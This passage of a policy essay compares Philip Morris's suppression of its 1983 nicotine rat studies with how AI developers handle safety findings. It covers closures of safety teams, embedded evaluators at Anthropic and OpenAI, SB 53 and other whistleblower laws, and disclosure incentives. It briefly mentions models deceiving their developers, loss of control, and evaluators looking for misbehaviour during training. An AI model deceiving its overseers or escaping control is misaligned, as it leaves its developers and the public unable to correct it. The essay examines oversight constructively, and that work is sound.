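AI safety findings can also go out of date faster than findings about nicotine. Nicotine has not changed since 1983, so the self-administration paper was still useful when *Psychopharmacology* published it 23 years later. Companies now replace AI models within months, so a developer that wanted to avoid the consequences of a bad finding might only have to delay it until the next model came out. But replacement also provides an honest reason to drop a study, since the result may not apply to the new model.

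*AI And The Merchants of Doubt*, a May 2026 essay, calls the tobacco analogy "tempting and treacherous". Tobacco companies spread doubt when scientists already knew enough to act, whereas the debate about AI is happening while the technology is still changing. An AI developer that calls the evidence uncertain may be right, which makes bad faith harder to detect than it was in the tobacco industry.

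The AI case is more worrying than the tobacco case because outsiders have less access to the product. Anyone could buy cigarettes, and other laboratories could buy nicotine and rats, so Philip Morris could only delay the discovery that rats will work to get nicotine. Only the developer and the people it invites can test an AI model before its release. Outsiders can try out a released model, but Abdalla and Abdalla note that critical research is almost impossible unless companies give access to systems they protect as trade secrets. If a developer ends a study of a model it never releases, nobody else can repeat the work.

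### What a closed team tells an outsider

Suppose a company closes a safety team and gives a vague reason. An outsider should treat the closure as evidence that the team found something bad only to the extent that companies are more likely to close teams that have made such a finding than teams that have not.

Suppose 100 of 200 teams have found something bad, and companies close 30 per cent of those teams and 10 per cent of the others. That makes 30 closed teams that had found something bad and 10 that had not, so learning that a team was closed raises the probability that it had found something bad from 50 to 75 per cent.

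But companies often reorganise. Suppose they close 25 per cent of the teams that have found nothing bad. They then close 30 teams with a bad finding and 25 without one, so the probability that a closed team had a bad finding is 30 in 55, or about 55 per cent. The outsider learns almost nothing from a closure, even though companies are just as likely as before to close a team after a bad finding.

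The general rule is:

odds after the closure = odds before × (chance of closure after a bad finding ÷ chance of closure otherwise)

In the first example the closure triples the odds that the team has made a bad finding, since 30 ÷ 10 = 3. In the second it multiplies them by only 1.2. The resulting probability also depends on the starting odds. If 20 per cent of teams have made a bad finding, tripling the odds raises the probability to only 43 per cent.

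A closure could even be reassuring. A company that fears publicity might be especially reluctant to close a team that has found something bad, because angry former employees could talk to reporters. If it closes 10 per cent of the teams with bad findings and 20 per cent of the others, an outsider who put the probability of a bad finding at 50 per cent should lower it to 33 per cent after a closure.

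All of these percentages are invented, and we cannot derive real ones from the Philip Morris case, because it is a single example of a company closing a laboratory after unwelcome findings. To estimate the ratio, we would need to know how often companies close such groups when nothing bad has turned up. The reorganisations at OpenAI and the mass layoffs at Microsoft suggest that these ordinary closures are fairly common and that 25 per cent may be more realistic than 10, but nobody has measured how often they happen.

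How a company closes a team can be better evidence of its motives than the closure itself. A company might merge a team into another during a general reorganisation whatever the team has found. The sudden halt to the experiments in Richmond is harder to explain as part of a reorganisation. Making scientists withdraw an accepted paper is stronger evidence that the findings were the reason, because companies rarely do that for routine reasons.

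### What silence tells an outsider

Usually a study's results just never appear, and there is no closure to interpret. Suppose developers test 1,000 systems, 300 of which have a certain hazard, and the test always detects it. Developers publish 80 per cent of the good results and 20 per cent of the bad ones.

Developers will then publish nothing about 240 of the 300 hazardous systems and 140 of the 700 safe ones. Of the 380 systems without published results, about 63 per cent are hazardous, compared with 30 per cent of all systems, even though no developer has said anything false.

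This happens because developers publish good results more readily than bad ones, not because they publish too little overall. If they published only 20 per cent of all results, good or bad, the probability of a hazard after silence would still be 30 per cent. If they published 60 per cent of the bad results, that probability would be about 46 per cent. Outsiders therefore have less reason to worry about silence from a developer with a record of publishing bad news.

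The example also generously assumes that the test catches every hazard and, more importantly, that outsiders know the developer ran it. Real tests miss some hazards. If the test detected only half of them, and developers treated the rest as good results, silence would raise the probability to about 52 per cent. If developers test only half of their systems and outsiders cannot tell which half, most of the silence comes from untested systems, and the probability rises only to about 39 per cent.

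Hardly anyone outside Philip Morris knew about the rat laboratory in 1983, so the public could not have learned anything from the lack of published results. AI developers often announce their safety teams and describe what they will study, so the public can learn more if a team later publishes nothing.

### Do AI developers generally silence their safety teams?

The tobacco case is particularly weak evidence about how common suppression is. People know about the Richmond laboratory because the suppression was striking and because Congress and the courts eventually exposed it. Company laboratories that published bad results without trouble do not become famous, so judging from famous cases makes suppression look more common than it is.

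Guest defends the broader claim by asking why the AI industry should be different from others that have lied to sell their products. That history is a good reason not to take a company at its word. But companies with the same temptation can behave differently, depending on what their employees will tolerate, how likely they are to get caught and whether they gain anything from a reputation for honesty. Of the six AI cases compared earlier, only Google's clearly involved an attempt to stop a publication.

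The evidence does not show that suppression is rare either, because developers choose which bad results to publish and outsiders can count only those. If Anthropic or OpenAI published ten worrying results in a year, that would be a good sign, but a weaker one if the company had found a hundred than if it had found twelve.

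## What would keep an in-house team's findings from being lost

People often say that a safety team should be independent, but a team can be free in one respect and tightly controlled in another. Independence has at least five parts, and the Richmond laboratory was weak in all of them:

| Part of independence | What a team needs | What happened in Richmond |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Money and staff that managers cannot cut off at short notice | Philip Morris stopped the work in an afternoon |
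| Data | Results that the company cannot put out of reach | Reports stayed in company files, but the scientists lost access |
| Publication | A right to publish that does not depend on the result | Managers approved a paper, then ordered its withdrawal |
| Reporting line | A way to reach people who are not responsible for the product | DeNoble briefed executives, but always through research managers |
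| Speech after leaving | Freedom to tell outsiders about hazards | DeNoble's agreement bound him until 1994 |

The safeguard DeNoble came closest to having was a reporting line to executives, but it did him little good because the executives who listened to him also had to defend the company in court. Money didn't help either, because a generous budget can pay for research without making the researchers independent if managers can end it at any time.

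### Publication rights and records

A researcher and an employer can agree on the right to publish before anyone knows the results. When a company sponsors research at a university, the two commonly agree that the company may read a manuscript before publication and ask for a short delay to file a patent or remove its confidential information. Under these agreements, the company cannot block a paper just because it dislikes the findings.

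With a clause like that, *Psychopharmacology* would probably have printed the self-administration paper in September 1983, and the tolerance study could have followed. DeNoble might have been able to get one, since he first turned the job down and then bargained over pay and equipment. But the clause would not have released the acetaldehyde results, which pointed to a possible product, or kept the laboratory open. The clause would also need to cover edits to papers, given the complaint at Google that lawyers had toned down a paper on language models.

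Keeping records protects results that nobody publishes. California's law on the most advanced AI models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires developers to publish certain safety documents. A developer may remove trade secrets from them, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

A five-year retention period would have been too short for Philip Morris. If it had started when the laboratory closed, it would have ended in April 1989, five years before DeNoble and Mele testified. Many of the company's reports survived anyway, but the unfinished experiments were lost, and no rule about keeping records could have preserved the trained rats. In AI research, the nearest equivalent to the rats is the version of the model the team tested. If a developer keeps the report but deletes the model, nobody can repeat the test.

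### A line to the board

SB 53 also makes the largest developers set up an anonymous internal reporting channel for staff who work on serious risks. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee who makes a report gets monthly updates, and the board hears about the reports and the company's responses every quarter. This helps when middle managers are keeping bad news from the company's leaders.

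Top executives at Philip Morris already knew the bad news, so a report to the board in 1983 would probably not have changed what the company did, but it might have limited what the company could later deny. A company lawyer could stop DeNoble from answering an executive's question during a tour of the laboratory, but a written answer in the board's papers would have been harder to get rid of, and a plaintiff's lawyer might one day have demanded to see it.

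A dispute at OpenAI suggests that access to the board may not protect the people who use it. Around the beginning of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

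The three researchers replied in an open letter, which Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes. They wrote that they had coordinated with board members and top executives about their outside contacts, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right, but if the letter is accurate, board members knew about the contacts and the researchers still lost their jobs.

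The dispute also matters because the Philip Morris paper eventually came out through informal contact, after DeNoble shared a draft with Jack Henningfield. If OpenAI's remaining staff become afraid to talk to outside researchers, they may stop sharing findings this way, even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals.

### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for having external evaluators work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Similarly, an outsider who tested only finished cigarettes in 1983 would not have learned about the laboratory's rat experiments.

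In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices.

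Anthropic has carried out its promise with one organisation so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

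OpenAI has kept less of its promise. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. But Altman had also promised employee-like access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access Transluce has is not comparable to an employee's.

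Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could see the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the programme but argued that it does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems fair.

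The details of these contracts would have made a difference in Richmond:

- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule at Philip Morris could have kept the acetaldehyde mixture secret as an unreleased product, but not the results on nicotine, which was in every cigarette the company sold.
- Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mele testified that Jim Charles told him the tolerance study could not appear because of what it showed. If Charles had said this to an evaluator on Apollo's terms, Philip Morris could have refused to confirm it, though the evaluator could have reported the refusal.
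- METR cannot see legally privileged material at Anthropic. At Philip Morris, this would have excluded the outside lawyers' frank analysis of how the rat experiments could hurt the company in court, but not the experiments themselves.

An evaluator with the rights METR has at Anthropic would probably have made the paper's 1983 withdrawal public within months. An evaluator without publication rights might have helped no more than Henningfield, who knew that the company had stopped the paper but had no official role in making it public.

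Even a good evaluator might not have saved the laboratory. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. A company can also let the evaluator's contract expire. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay.

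### Whistleblower laws

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, forbids employers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and they may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The statute, as published by FindLaw, also forbids any policy or contract that prevents such a report. Employers must give staff written notice of their rights every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

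SB 53 does not include scientific journals, newspapers or outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. If California had had a similar law for cigarettes in 1983, and DeNoble had worked there, it could have protected him for reporting his findings to the attorney general but not for sending them to *Psychopharmacology*.

He would also have had trouble showing that smoking met SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Cigarettes kill far more than 50 people, but one at a time and over decades. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the single-incident rule because an AI model might also harm many people separately. It adds that contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A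 lawsuit by the employee is probably a bigger deterrent.

Another part of SB 53 might have helped DeNoble more. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee who reasonably believes the company has made one can report it to the authorities. The laboratory's tolerance results contradicted one of the cigarette industry's claims about nicotine. A protected report could have started an official inquiry years before 1994. The report might not have informed the public, though, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law.

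New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares with California's:

| Law | In force from | Whistleblower protection | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | None in the act itself | No |
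| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | Yes, from 2028 |

New York's gap in whistleblower protection is smaller than it looks, because the state's general whistleblower law already covers dangers to public health and safety, including significant harm to one person, and protects more than just employees, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. Illinois and California's SB 53 both require monthly updates to the reporting employee and quarterly summaries to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine credits Illinois with going beyond California on these points.

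Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has extended an existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors and former employees, so it would have suited DeNoble in 1986 better than a law covering only current staff. But it protects people who report breaches, and a worrying result may not involve one. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would protect AI workers under federal law.

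### Exit agreements and confidentiality

Companies can also restrict what people say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Those who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. After press reports, OpenAI removed the terms, said it would not take away anyone's vested shares, and released most former employees from the promise. The company clearly carried out this voluntary change.

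The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. SB 53 has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but it does not list the public among the recipients of protected disclosures.

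Once the laboratory had closed, the most useful safeguard would have been an exception for health hazards in DeNoble's confidentiality agreement. With one, the self-administration paper could have appeared in 1986, two years before the Cipollone verdict, instead of in 2006. A ban on agreements not to criticise would not have helped him, because his agreement covered confidential research.

But the exception would have had to be very clear. If an exception is vague, a company can still use a letter to frighten people who cannot afford a lawsuit.

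### Duties to report hazards

The safeguards so far mostly depend on somebody choosing to speak, whereas a reporting duty requires the company to disclose. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives that state's corresponding deadlines as 72 hours and 24 hours.

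In 1983 the FDA did not regulate cigarettes, so Philip Morris would first have needed an agency to report to. Even then, a duty to report incidents, like the one in SB 53, would have missed the rat experiments because they were research results. Such a duty may also miss serious AI failures. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer count separately.

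When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relied on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The attorney general claims that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company lacks transparency, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI developer has identified the same problem. Whatever the outcome, a lawsuit can force a company to open its files, as the tobacco cases did.

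One part of SB 53 does apply to research. Large developers must send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. If Philip Morris had been under a similar duty, officials might have learned about the rat experiments while the laboratory was still running. But the state keeps the summaries confidential, so they would have helped smokers only if officials had acted on them.

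From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the law and to publish a redacted report. But these laws let a company write much of its own safety framework, so a company with weak rules can still do well in an audit. Philip Morris's own rules let managers withhold almost anything, and an auditor who checked only whether they had followed those rules might have found little wrong in 1983.

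As introduced in 2025, one California bill (SB 813) proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and another (AB 1405) proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register could help outsiders notice an auditor with a poor record, but it would not make auditors independent of the companies that hire them.

### Secrets, dangerous findings and auditors' fees

AI developers do have valuable secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they worry about embedded staff taking information to rivals, and that negotiators have discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work. But to judge a risk, an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people familiar with the talks. OpenAI denied wanting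 to approve the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions.

A reasonable compromise is to allow redactions, let the evaluator explain how they affect the conclusions, and send the complete report to someone else. At OpenAI, Transluce will explain the effect of any redactions and send the complete report to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee is still part of OpenAI, so a public authority would be a better recipient for findings that embarrass the whole company.

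Some findings are dangerous to publish for reasons unrelated to the company's interests. A report on how a model helps someone make a biological weapon could help a reader make one, whereas nobody could have used the rat experiments that way. But an evaluator can usually publish the conclusion that the safeguards failed and leave out the method. So it is a little worrying that SecureBio, the nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review.

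Auditors who depend on the companies they audit are also a problem. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. This arrangement may be hard to repeat on a large scale. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

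Companies could instead pay into a common fund, but that would not be enough if the industry ran it. Cigarette makers paid for outside research through such a fund, the Council for Tobacco Research. Who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who pays, and Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own. A regulator could assign evaluators and collect the fees, which would make it harder for a developer to replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one.

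### When disclosure discourages research

A duty to disclose bad results can discourage a company from looking for them. Philip Morris set up its rat laboratory voluntarily. If it had known in 1980 that it would have to publish everything, it might never have hired DeNoble, and Congress would have had no results to uncover.

The incentive is easy to describe. Suppose a study is worth B to the company, there is a probability p that the result is bad, a probability q that a bad result becomes public, and a loss L if it does. A company that cares only about money runs the study if:

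B > p × q × L

In an invented example, a study is worth $2 million to a company but has a 20 per cent chance of a bad result, which would cost the company $20 million if it became public. If only one bad result in ten becomes public, the expected loss is $400,000, so the company runs the study. If the law makes every bad result public, the expected loss rises to $4 million, so the company doesn't run it. A rule meant to reveal hazards could therefore leave everyone knowing less about them.

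One remedy is to require companies to run the study as well as disclose its results. In this example, the expected penalty for not running the study would have to be more than $2 million, but Illinois caps the civil penalty for a first violation at $1 million. Confidential reporting to a regulator would reduce the company's loss, but the public would then depend on the regulator to act.

SB 53 only partly solves the problem. It requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow that description. But they can largely choose which tests to promise, and a developer that plans fewer tests will have fewer bad results to report.

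When an outside evaluator can choose what to investigate, the company no longer makes that decision alone. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that METR will set its own priorities within that run. The agreement does not yet cover OpenAI's other training runs.
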